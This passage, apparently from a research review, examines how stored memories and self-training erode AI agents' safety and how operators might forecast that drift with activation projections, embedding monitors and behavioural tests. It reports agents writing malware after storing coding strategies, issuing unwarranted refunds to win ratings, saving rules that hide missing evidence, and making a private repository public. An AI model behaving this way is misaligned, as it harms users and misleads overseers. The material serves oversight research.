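The neutral entries are necessary because memory length alone can change behaviour. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how often models left out information that a user needed for a decision. With Gemini, the rate was 0.16 without a memory, 0.40 with a long memory that lacked a certain preference, and 0.63 with a long memory that contained it. About half of the increase from 0.16 to 0.63 therefore came from the long memory rather than the preference. A short memory containing the preference gave a rate of 0.64, so comparing only the short and long memories that contained it would have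 missed the effect of length.

The neutral text also has to resemble real work. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether long coding sessions make models less assistant-like than meaningless filler of equal length does. They do, but a shuffled session or somebody else's session had nearly the same effect. If an operator used filler as the control for a memory about invoices, the reading would include the effect that any text about office work has on the model.

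Even harmless text can affect a model's answers. Ding and colleagues inserted short exchanges about unit conversions, note headings or numbered lists into coding sessions. On a scale from 0 to 3, the rating for assistant-like answers rose from 1.54 to between 1.90 and 2.16. Averaging over several neutral entries makes the control depend less on the quirks of any one entry.

### When the control reverses the answer

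*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) is the closest test of the subtraction step, and the sign of its result depended on the choice of control. Jumle recorded how a statement such as "I can't stand jazz music" changed the activations on a follow-up message, stored the difference, and added it back in a later conversation that did not contain the statement. The experiments used two Qwen models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

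Subtracting the activations for the opposite statement ("I'm a huge jazz fan") made the models avoid what the user disliked, but subtracting the average activations for similar statements, such as disliking rock or pop, made them recommend it. With the average subtracted, the larger model suggested Miles Davis, Bill Evans or Chet Baker when asked for music to cook to. Subtracting the activations recorded without any statement also pushed replies toward what the user disliked.

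Subtracting a statement's opposite cancels the topic they share and leaves the attitude. Subtracting a neutral entry about invoices cancels neither, so the entry "Never flatter the user" might give a positive sycophancy reading simply because it mentions flattery, although an agent that read it would presumably flatter less. For entries that forbid or reject something, the operator should add an opposite entry ("Always flatter the user") as a second control and check that the sign of the reading makes sense. It is uncertain how often the sign would be wrong, because Jumle's result rests on only seven or eight dislikes and on late layers, whereas trait directions usually come from the middle of the network.

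The same experiments show why the individual readings matter. Jumle also stored 15 broader leanings, such as being vegetarian or having a tight budget. On a scale from −1 to 1, the stored difference moved replies toward the user's leaning by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one. With the statement itself in the prompt, the shifts were 0.72 and 0.81. Stored facts did worse than leanings. Given the stored difference for a dog's name, the model might keep repeating "Pepper" instead of answering. Jumle argues that a stored difference is a fixed average, while attention recomputes a memory's effect for every question. An average over probes could likewise hide the effect of an entry that matters only in one kind of situation.

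### A worked example

An agent that prepares invoices is about to save the instruction "Accept the user's figures unless asked to check them." The operator uses four probes and the sycophancy direction, though a real test would need many more probes. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Probe prompt | No memory | Neutral entries | New entry | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User states a wrong total | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
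| User asks for praise of a weak business plan | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| User asks for a soup recipe | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| User insists on a wrong date | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

The shift is the reading with the new entry minus the reading with the neutral entries. Without this control, the average shift would have been 1.4, of which 0.3 comes from having an entry in the context, whatever its content.

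To interpret a shift of 1.1, the operator needs past cases. Suppose the operator has put 40 other entries into the context one at a time, asked the usual 200 questions each time, and found that the sycophancy score rises by about 12 points per unit of shift. The prediction errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. The new entry should then raise the score by about 13 points, with a plausible range of 3 to 23.

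The spread also determines where to set the alarm. If the operator wants to keep out entries that raise the score by more than 10 points, rejecting only those with a predicted rise above 10 would miss many of them. With a limit of 5 points, which corresponds to a shift of 0.42, an entry at the limit has about a 16% chance of a true rise above 10. If the predictions were typically off by 10 points instead of 5, that chance would be 31%. Imprecise predictions can make the alarm useless even if the projection correlates with behaviour.

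### Weighting by the chance of retrieval

The shift of 1.1 applies only when the entry is in the context. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes agents that load their whole memory file into the system prompt every time, so each entry's chance of being in the context is 1. In agents that search a large store, that chance can be low even for a relevant entry. One method in *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) brought up the relevant memory only 22% of the time in a store of 2,048 memories.

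Suppose the invoice agent would retrieve the new entry for 60% of prompts like the wrong total, 10% of those like the business plan or the wrong date, and none like the soup recipe. The average chance is 20%, and multiplying it by the average shift gives 0.22. But that is too low. Weighting each probe separately gives

(0.6 × 2.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 + 0.1 × 1.2) / 4 = 0.41

The result is almost twice as high because the agent retrieves the entry on the tasks where it has the most effect. This will often happen, since memory search selects entries relevant to the task. The probes also have to represent each kind of task about as often as it occurs in real use, or the average will be misleading.

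Even the correct average can hide a serious fault in one type of task. For example, an agent might handle soup recipes well but accept wrong totals on most invoices. The operator should therefore also set a limit for each type of task, and apply it to the reading without multiplying by the probability that the entry is retrieved.

### Entries in combination

The combined effect of several memories may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the instruction to accept the user's figures shifts the projection by 1.1, and a note that the user is an experienced accountant shifts it by 0.3. Together they might shift it by 2.1 instead of 1.4, because the note gives the agent a reason to follow the instruction. Another entry, about checking totals before sending an invoice, might cancel most of that combined shift. A store of 50 entries contains 1,225 pairs alone, so testing every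 combination is impractical.

The operator can instead run the agent's own search on each probe, once with the current store and once with the new entry added, and compare the activations. This comparison accounts for how likely the search is to retrieve the new entry and how the retrieved memories interact. It also detects when the new entry pushes an old one out of the context, which tests of single entries would miss. This can happen because many agents retrieve a fixed number of memories. If the displaced entry was the one about checking totals, an otherwise harmless addition could make the agent more deferential.

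Repeated entries can also affect retrieval. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* found that storing the same fact three times made one search method retrieve it less often, in 40% of cases instead of 60% for a store of 64. The method looked for unusually high similarity scores, and three copies made a high score less unusual.

The whole-store test should also compare the current store with the one the agent had at deployment. Otherwise many small shifts could accumulate unnoticed, as they can with nightly weight updates.

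### Whether the projection saves any work

The projection needs no generated answers, unlike a behavioural test of each entry, and the same activations can be used to score every trait. If an agent saves 30 entries a day and the operator tracks seven traits, a behavioural test with 200 answers per trait for each entry requires generating and rating 42,000 answers a day. The projection requires 3,000 short forward passes, plus the neutral runs, which the operator can reuse for entries of similar length.

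The operator should probably run the projection on every entry and the behavioural test on those with high readings. The operator should also test a random sample of entries with low readings to estimate how many harmful ones the projection misses.

### A projection that recovered without the behaviour

The main evidence against relying on projections in long contexts comes from Ding and colleagues. They collected 57 long sessions, nearly all of them coding work, copied the context at various points, and added an unrelated question to each copy, such as one about the model's favourite programming language. A judge rated how closely the answer matched the usual assistant manner, from 0 to 3. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower than they did after filler. The drop often appeared within the first 25 steps.

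One of the models, Qwen3-32B, has open weights, and its score fell by an average of 0.47 across the 57 sessions. For this model, Ding and colleagues also used the axis from *The Assistant Axis*. This axis points from a model's average activation when it plays other characters to its average activation as the default assistant. The coding session had moved the model's projection away from the assistant end. The team measured this shift and pushed the activations back at layer 32 by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times its size.

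The projection recovered steadily, but the judge's score for the behaviour fell by 0.24, and the correlation between the two was −0.80. If that correlation covers only the four doses, including zero, chance would produce one at least as strong, in either direction, about a third of the time. So the result is not good evidence that the push made the behaviour worse, but it also gives no sign that restoring the projection restores the behaviour.

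Ding and colleagues limit their conclusion to this layer and these doses. They didn't check whether the pushed model still wrote fluently, and clumsy text could have lowered the scores. They also measured whether the model talks about itself like an assistant, which is different from whether it flatters users or causes harm. In *The Assistant Axis*, pushing models toward the assistant end of the axis reduced harmful answers to prompts that had them play a dangerous character. The axis evidently affects some behaviour, but apparently not the way of speaking that changes in coding sessions.

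A forecast can still work to some extent despite this, because a projection can predict a behaviour without causing it. Position along the same axis in one turn correlated at 0.39–0.52 with how often the model answered a harmful question in the next. But the angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the assistant, and the demon produced more harmful answers, so an operator should use a direction for the particular trait instead of a general distance from the assistant. A projection that correlates with a behaviour without causing it may also stop predicting it when the type of memory changes. An operator who calibrates on instructions about invoices should therefore recalibrate before scoring summaries of long coding sessions.

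### Text embeddings for closed models

Users of closed models can't read activations, but they can compute embeddings of the text with a separate model. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, uses them to monitor coding agents such as Claude Code. The operator writes short example sentences, called anchors, some describing good habits and others describing known mistakes. For each new prompt q, the system calculates the cosine similarity with every anchor and compares the closest ones:

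drift(q) = mean similarity to the 3 nearest good anchors − mean similarity to the 3 nearest bad anchors

The means can give some anchors more weight than others. A score below −0.032 triggers an alert, as does a similarity of 0.538 or more to any single bad anchor. For example, if the three nearest good anchors average 0.49 and the three nearest bad ones average 0.53, the score of −0.04 triggers an alert.

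The AUC was 0.83 on prompts from real sessions that Wang had not used for tuning, with a language model supplying the correct labels. But the result depends heavily on how the anchors are worded. When they were general principles such as "verify before claiming done", the AUC on an artificial test set was 0.51, no better than chance. Rewriting them as concrete first-person actions raised it to 0.79. Embeddings evidently respond to the form of a sentence as well as its meaning, so anchors for memory entries would have to be written like memory entries.

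Nobody has shown that scoring an entry this way would predict its effect on an agent. Wang's system scores the user's prompts, not the effects of memories. It also adds its alerts to the agent's context, where they can affect the agent's behaviour. In tests on six models, the alerts made agents less likely to fabricate information but slightly worse at refusing destructive commands, though the decline was not significant. Wang suspects that refusals got worse because the alert described the bad behaviour. An operator who scores memories would do better to send the warning to a person than to the agent.

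Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose embeddings for a different purpose, which is to detect when a memory departs from what originally happened. Their example is a user who says "I like mild spicy food". After repeated summaries, the memory reads "loves very spicy food", and the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. They define this semantic drift as

δ = 1 − cos(E(M), E(K))

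where E(M) is the embedding of the current memory and E(K) that of the true record, which in practice would be an unedited log. If the two have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the drift is 0.1. In their framework, called SSGM, the system also rejects new memories that contradict a protected set of core facts, and it periodically corrects the store against the log. The framework is conceptual, and they list its expected benefits as hypotheses for others to test.

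The formula measures a memory entry's accuracy, not its effect on the agent's character. A faithful note that a correction annoyed the user has almost no semantic drift, but it could make the agent deferential. The instruction to accept the user's figures would also pass the contradiction check, unless the protected set included a rule such as "correct wrong totals". Adding rules of conduct to the core facts would be a simple improvement, but it would catch only the changes somebody had anticipated.

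Embeddings are also a poor way to tell whether a statement still applies. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* tested a similarity search for earlier constraints. The search returned results in 16–37% of the stores that contained no relevant constraint, because the topic matched.

The behavioural test is still possible on a closed model, with a neutral entry as the control, but the number of answers matters a lot. When Ding and colleagues compared five answers from DeepSeek V3 after a coding session with five after filler, the model seemed more assistant-like after the coding session, by one point out of three. When they repeated the test through another provider with 125 answers in each condition, the model was less assistant-like after the coding session, by 0.44 points.

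## Agents that store or train on their own experience

Scoring memory entries one at a time works best when a few are harmful and the rest are fine. In several recent studies, agents became less safe even though nobody had planted anything harmful in their memory or training data. Much of what they stored or trained on was ordinary work that a human reviewer would have approved, such as fixing software bugs or putting dishes away. A forecast has to handle such cases because most of what a deployed agent stores will be similarly ordinary.

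### Memories of ordinary work

The largest drop in refusals occurred in a coding agent. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested SE-Agent, which condenses its past attempts at a task into strategies for later ones. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and practiced on 50 real software bugs over three rounds. They then put its strategies into the prompt and asked it to write 160 pieces of malware. Its refusal rate was 54.4% with the strategies, compared with 99.4% without them, and attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of requests presumably produced incomplete or irrelevant code. The share of bugs it fixed also rose, from 46% to 60%, so an operator who watched only performance would have kept the strategies.

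The memories may not explain the whole drop, because the prompt changed too. The original prompt told the model only that it was a helpful coding assistant. The new one also told it to learn from earlier successful tasks and use their strategies, and Shao and colleagues didn't test that instruction with empty or unrelated memories. The prompt's wording does affect the agent's behavior. When they told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, refusals recovered to 66.9%, attack success fell to 13.1%, and the agent still fixed 60% of the bugs.

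Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ran a broader test with a better control. Their agents gathered experience only from benign tasks, on simulated websites or in a simulated household, and then faced harmful ones. In the offline version, the agent extracts reusable workflows from a fixed set of tasks and the memory then stays frozen. Attack success, here the percentage of harmful tasks that the agent carries out, rose in all 21 comparisons:

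| Model | Browser tasks (BrowserART) | Web tasks (Agent-SafetyBench) | Household tasks (SafeAgentBench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
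| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

In the online version, the agent adds to its memory after every task and retrieves the three most relevant entries for the next one. To check whether the longer prompt was responsible, Zhao and colleagues replaced the entries with wordier system instructions of the same average length:

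| Model | Browser: no memory | Own memories | Longer prompt | Household: no memory | Own memories | Longer prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

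Prompt length explains little of the rise. But in the household prompts, the memories come with an instruction to discuss whether each one is useful "and then take action". The longer prompt omits this instruction, which could itself push an agent to act. A stricter control would keep the instruction and replace the memories with unrelated entries.

Zhao and colleagues think this happens because these memories record how to finish a task but never when to decline one. In one household test, the agent was asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved a lesson about activating key components, such as lights, before doing anything else, cited the lesson as relevant, and planned to light the candle and shut it in the cabinet. Two other results support this explanation. Retrieving more entries made agents less safe, even though each entry was harmless. And when the team added records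 of the agent refusing 50 harmful tasks, attack success rose much less. The agent also completed fewer benign tasks, apparently because it had begun to refuse those too.

### Shortcuts that earn good feedback

An agent whose memories include feedback can learn to pursue positive feedback. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with six past interactions, three successful and three failed. In the customer-service example, the memory listed a success rate of 99.5% for refunds and 2% for explaining the policy. When a customer asked about the exchange policy, the agent issued a full refund and cited those figures.

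None of the seven models gave an unsafe answer without the memories. With them, in one of the three runs, GPT-5 gave 14 unsafe answers out of 40 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 39. The researchers had written the memories by hand to favour the wrong action, so the result shows what a skewed memory can do but provides little evidence of how often an agent would build one.

In a separate experiment, Shao and colleagues started a customer-service agent with an empty memory and had it handle 100 simulated requests, saving the customer's rating after each one. The same model, Qwen2.5-72B, played both the agent and the customer. Every ten rounds, they gave the agent ten test queries. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and from then on associated refunds with high ratings.

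This is a plausible account of a single run, but the measurements are coarse. An agent with a 10% failure rate would still pass all ten queries about 35% of the time, so a gradual decline before round 60 could have gone unnoticed. The published instructions for the simulated rater are also for a different scenario, in which a customer gives high marks only to a salesperson who lies about a drone. It is therefore unclear what the raters in the refund run rewarded.

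In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure endogenous misalignment, meaning misalignment that an agent's own updates cause under realistic user pressure and feedback, without an adversary. Misalignment has emerged after K updates if J(A_K) < J(A₀), where J(A) is the share of tasks that agent A handles safely. Their benchmark tests a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, the assistant does five ordinary tasks, during which it may rewrite its operating instructions, memory or tools, and then takes five safety tests with updating switched off.

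The failures often come from a lesson that the assistant applies too widely. After criticism of one task, an assistant saved a rule to present reconstructed information confidently and leave out notes about missing evidence. Later, a user wanted a summary of a client workshop that had no minutes. The assistant inferred five commitments from the attendees' roles and marked the draft as ready to use, although it did mention that no minutes existed. (The user had asked for the inferences to appear as confirmed outcomes, so the saved rule wasn't the only pressure.)

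| | Safety tests failed after updates |
| --- | --- |
| All agents | 43.9% (316 of 720) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40.8% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 30.0% |
| Updates to tools and skills | 55.8% |
| Updates to operating instructions | 38.8% |
| Updates to memory | 37.1% |

The same agents without updates failed none of the 720 tests, because an automated search rewrote the tests to find ones that the updated agent failed and the original passed. Across all the versions that the search tried, the updated agents failed 32.2% and the originals 24.3%. This gap of about eight points is a fairer estimate of the updates' effect, though probably still too high for ordinary use, since the search targeted such failures. The updates also raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%.

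For a forecast, the important difference between the entries is whether their wording reveals a problem. A rule to leave out notes about missing evidence sounds bad, so a judge model could flag it before the agent saved it. The lesson about activating key components would be harder to catch this way because it sounds harmless.

### Training on self-made problems

Self-training can reduce safety even when all the data consist of correct answers to harmless problems. In Absolute-Zero, a method that Shao and colleagues examined, a model invents coding problems and solves them. A Python program checks the answers, and reinforcement learning rewards correct ones. Safety fell on every benchmark they report for four Qwen2.5 models:

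| Starting model | HarmBench, safe | HEx-PHI, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | Malware requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Base 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Coder 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

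Some of the HarmBench drops are small enough that they could be due to chance, since the test has only 400 prompts. Chance can't explain the declines on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000.

SEAgent, a 7-billion-parameter agent that operates a computer, trains on increasingly difficult tasks set by another model. After this training, the share of risky tasks it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For phishing websites, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. The agent also began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused, such as inserting a horrific picture into a normal video to frighten viewers.

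Training on an agent's own solutions can make it less safe even without reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues collected the correct solutions from an Absolute-Zero run and trained the original Coder 7B model to imitate them. Its safe rate on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, a larger drop than with reinforcement learning. They found nothing unsafe in the data. Projection difference would probably have given little warning either, since earlier versions of the same model wrote the answers. They favour the explanation that safety training changes a model only superficially, so any intensive training on solving tasks can weaken its effects. That fits the finding by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues that ordinary instruction data made Llama-3 more compliant with harmful requests.

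The damage is hard to reverse completely. After further training on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, the Base 7B model reached 62.75% on HarmBench, still below its original 64.0%.

### Lost refusals and changed character

Several different changes can lower an agent's refusal rate, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that the agent's character has changed. The coding agent wrote malware when asked, but Shao and colleagues didn't check whether it had also become malicious or sycophantic in unrelated conversations.

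Memories can make an agent less safe simply by making it more competent. Zhao and colleagues had annotators examine the cases in which memories turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household setting, the main cause in 38.9% of these cases was that the memories helped the model produce a correctly formatted plan. Formatting errors had previously stopped it from completing the task, so it became more dangerous even though it was no more willing to do the task.

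Another possible explanation is a mistaken belief. An agent that reads that refunds succeed 99.5% of the time may issue them because that evidence favours them. Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers in all ten customer-service cases but in none of the ten finance cases. It also sent a patient with a gunshot wound to the emergency room, although its memory recorded a low satisfaction rate for that advice. A general shift toward pleasing people would presumably have appeared more evenly across domains.

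A trait direction could therefore miss much of the harm in these studies. An agent might, like the fine-tuned Llama-3, still separate harmful requests from harmless ones internally but comply more often. Its projection on the evil direction might then barely change while its projection on a compliance direction rose a lot. A trait direction could also suggest that a trait has changed when it hasn't. Tang and colleagues' hallucination vector affected refusals much more than hallucination, so the projection on it could rise in an agent that invents nothing. An operator should track a compliance direction alongside the traits and include harmful requests among the probe prompts, since a memory that weakens refusals may have no visible effect on answers to harmless questions.

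None of the three studies measured projections on trait directions. Zhao and colleagues traced how strongly the memories influenced the output of three Qwen3 models and found a substantial influence across most layers. But their measure multiplies attention by the absolute value of a gradient, which discards the sign, so it can't show whether the memories pushed toward compliance or away from it.

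Some results hint at a wider change. When Shao and colleagues gave agents broken tools, the number of fabricated results out of 30 rose from 19 to 22 for Qwen3-Coder and from 18 to 21 for GPT-4.1 when the agents had memories of earlier tasks, but three extra cases per model could easily be chance. In Das and colleagues' experiments, Kimi K2.5 kept unsupported claims in 69.6% of its reasoning traces after updates, compared with 43.3% without updates. That looks like growing overconfidence, which a hallucination direction might detect, although the traces come from tests chosen because updated agents failed them.

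### Gradual, early and sudden declines

The studies found declines of different shapes, and each favours a different check. In Absolute-Zero, the safe rate on HarmBench drifted down over 200 training steps, with a test every ten steps. In Zhao and colleagues' household runs, with a test every 20 steps, attack success rose sharply at the start and then levelled off, and no model returned to its original level. The refund agent collapsed after one event. Nobody has run the three checks below on these agents, so the table is a judgement based on how each check works:

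| Decline | Score for each update | Running total | Periodic behavioural test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual | Probably misses it | Catches it | Catches it if compared with the original model |
| Early jump, then plateau | Misses it if the control entries have the same effect | Catches it if counted from an empty memory | Catches it if the first test precedes the first memory |
| Sudden collapse | Best chance of catching it beforehand | Gives no early warning | Catches it, up to one interval late |

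A running total suits the gradual decline for the same reason that it suits nightly weight updates.

Scoring memory entries against neutral ones about the same kind of work may miss the early jump. If Zhao and colleagues are right, any record of finished work makes an agent more inclined to act, so subtracting the effect of the neutral entries would hide the change. The operator therefore also needs to compare the agent's behavior with the whole store to its behavior with no memory at all.

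If the operator first measures the agent after it has handled 20 tasks, the baseline already includes much of the damage, so later readings look stable.

Scoring the refund interaction before the agent saved it might have prevented the sudden collapse. The score would have to take the rest of the memory store into account, because one good rating influences the agent more if its earlier explanations of the policy earned poor ones. A periodic test would detect the problem within ten rounds, but the agent might have issued several unwarranted refunds by then.

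The plateau may not be permanent. Zhao and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3-32B, for more than 800 steps on web tasks, and attack success rose from about 52% to just over 55%. With 657 tests per measurement, a three-point difference between two readings could easily be chance, so the evidence that attack success kept rising is the trend across the whole run. The plateau appeared in a household environment, and a run on web tasks doesn't show that the household curves would have started to rise again.

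### Does a 1% loss per generation compound?

A simple argument suggests that small losses become serious over many updates. If each generation of an agent keeps 99% of the previous one's safety, then after n generations

Sₙ = S₀ × 0.99ⁿ

Since 0.99⁵⁰ is 0.605, an agent would lose about 40% of its original safety after 50 generations. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the proportional loss is the same every time, whatever happened before, and that nothing is ever recovered. Other patterns that also begin with a 1% loss give very different totals:

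| Pattern of losses | Lost after 50 generations |
| --- | --- |
| 1% of what remains, every time | 39.5% |
| 1% of the original level, every time | 50% |
| Each loss half the size of the previous one | 2% |
| Each proportional loss 5% larger than the previous one | 88% |

If each generation has an independent 1% chance of permanently breaking a safeguard, the chance of at least one break in 50 generations is also 39.5%. But the chances may not be independent. If 1% of agents have a flawed feedback system that breaks their safeguard in the first generation, and the others never break, the risk at the start is 1%, but the share of broken agents after 50 generations is still only 1%. Dependence can also raise the risk, as when one rewarded refund makes the next one more likely.

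The measured declines don't follow a constant rate. If every 20 tasks in Zhao and colleagues' long run count as a generation, the run had about 40 generations. A 1% loss in each would have reduced the share of harmful tasks handled safely from 48% to 32%, but the share fell only to about 45%, a loss of roughly 0.16% per generation. SE-Agent lost nearly half its refusals in three rounds, or about 18% per round, if the memories caused the whole drop. Neither rate is a safe basis for predicting the fiftieth generation.

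The compounding argument is more useful for planning tests. Suppose an agent answers 70% of 400 harmful prompts safely, and that rate falls by a relative 1% each generation. The first loss is 0.7 percentage points, while the standard error of the difference between two such tests is about 3.2 points if each uses fresh prompts. Comparing each version with the one before would almost never reveal the decline, but comparing it with the original would reveal it after about ten generations, when the gap reaches two standard errors. Using the same prompts each time should reveal it sooner, because differences in prompt difficulty then cancel out.

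## Stored facts about a user that change an agent's conduct

Agents save facts about their users as well as records of past tasks. Even a true, harmless fact, such as a user's occupation, illness or dislike of queues, can change what the agent does on an unrelated task. How to forecast such a change depends on whether a particular fact causes it or any user profile would, and the evidence on that is mixed.

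### From skimmed novels to a skipped backup

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether personal preferences change the settings an agent chooses when it calls a tool. One of their scenarios concerns Marcus, who manages the product catalogue of an online shop. He asks the agent to merge a supplier's large seasonal update into the live catalogue, a few days before a sale. Three settings of the merge tool matter, and the designers expected Marcus's memories to change all of them:

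| Setting | Expected without the memories | Expected with them | What the agent remembers about Marcus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation | Comprehensive | Quick | He gets through novels with a "quick scan" of each chapter |
| Duplicate detection | Deep | Basic | He gives new gadgets only a "basic check" |
| Snapshot for undoing the merge | Yes | No | He never backs up his phone photos |

With all three changes, a wrong price could reach customers and the shop would have no snapshot to restore. Marcus makes the same request with and without the memories, so the sale doesn't explain the difference.

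The degradation rate is the share of critical settings for which the agent chooses a worse value with memories than without them. If the agent chose quick validation and skipped the snapshot but kept deep duplicate detection, two of the three settings would be worse, a rate of 0.67. The control memories were equally long but covered neutral matters, such as Marcus's favourite coffee. The benchmark has 105 scenarios in seven fields, from healthcare to marketing, and covers five kinds of preference: speed, thrift, simplicity, comfort with risk, and self-reliance. Across eight models, the degradation rate was 0.38 to 0.83 with these preferences in memory and 0.05 to 0.12 with the control memories.

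These rates are worst cases, because a language model revised each scenario over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible, and the team kept the strongest version. They show how far a harmless memory can push an agent but don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

Some of the effect comes from words the memories share with the merge tool, whose options include "quick" and "basic". When Dabas and colleagues swapped in memories from another scenario that had the same kind of preference but no shared words, the excess over the neutral rate fell from 0.742 to 0.632 in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.430 to 0.177 in GPT-5.4. So an entry's effect depends partly on the wording of tools the agent will use later, and the operator may not know that wording when the agent saves the entry.

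Memory software can make things worse by dropping context. It might turn a note that Marcus skims novels into a note that he prefers speed, which sounds like an instruction for work. The operator should therefore score the text that the software actually stores.

Real tools have similar weaknesses. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools with a language model, which flagged 10% as vulnerable. They tried to cause drift in 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. If those rates hold for the whole list, about 14% of the tools are vulnerable and the scan missed roughly four in ten of them. These estimates are rough because the attempts succeeded with only three unflagged tools. In one test, the agent made a private code repository public even though the repository held code subject to health privacy law.

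### Measuring the push at the moment of choice

Dabas and colleagues also projected the effect of memories onto a behavioural direction, which few researchers have done. Using Llama-3.3-70B, they wrote out each tool call until just before the critical value, so that the next token would decide between, say, "comprehensive" and "quick". They computed a direction for each preference from opposed system prompts, much as in the persona vector method. Then they subtracted the activation without memories from the activation with them and projected the difference onto that direction.

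For all five preferences, the biased memories moved the model further along the direction than the neutral ones did. Pushing the activation back restored the correct value in 49 of the 66 scenarios where the memories had changed the call. This result covers only one model, but it is more encouraging than Ding and colleagues' experiment on coding sessions, in which the projection recovered but the behaviour didn't.

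The team took these readings at the tool call, with the memories already in place. To forecast the effect of a proposed entry, an operator could add it to the context and take the same readings on half-finished calls to the agent's most consequential tools. But the same forward pass gives the probability of "quick", which is the behaviour being forecast. For a setting with a few known options, the projection saves no work over testing the behaviour directly. It would help more with conduct that shows only in long answers.

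### Prompts and filters

A system prompt telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the neutral rate of 0.07. A filter in which Qwen3-8B kept only the memories it considered relevant to the request removed every biased memory in the benchmark. That test was easy because all the memories were about private life and all the tasks were about work.

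The filter did worse on 50 cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant memories, keeping only 61.0% of the relevant ones and letting through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. Judging relevance in these cases took some reasoning. For example, a note that the user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics matters for meal planning because it suggests the user is vegetarian. A strict filter would have protected Marcus's catalogue, but it would also discard many of the facts that make memory useful.

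### Different reasoning behind a plausible answer

A stored fact can also change a model's reasoning while the answer still looks sensible. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *DRIFTLENS* with 422 questions that call for judgement and have no single right answer. Before each question they placed a fact about the user, such as age, occupation or disability, that annotators considered irrelevant to the question. Another language model then labelled each step of the written reasoning as based on social, practical, protective (preventing harm) or personal (inner experience) values, which were divided into 11 subcategories.

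They compare the labels with those from the same question without the fact, using two distances between 0 and 1. Dynamic time warping (DTW) lines up the two sequences in order, lets one step match several, and divides the number of mismatches by the length of the longer sequence. The second distance, SRI, averages two numbers: the share of steps that need editing to turn one sequence into the other, and the difference in how often each label occurs. Suppose the reasoning without the fact goes protective, practical, social:

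| Reasoning with the fact | DTW | SRI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protective, protective, practical, social | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Social, practical, protective | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Personal, personal, social | 0.67 | 0.74 |

DTW ignores a repeated point. It also gives the same distance whether the order or the values change, while SRI distinguishes the two kinds of change.

All ten kinds of fact changed the reasoning of all four models. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) ranged from about 0.35 to 0.98, relative to the variation between answers when nothing is added. If the distances are normally distributed, a randomly chosen answer with the fact drifts further than one without it about 60% of the time for the smallest effect and 76% for the largest. The effects were largest in Qwen3-4B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Filler words and stray punctuation had no significant effect in the two models tested with them,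 so the measure responds to content.

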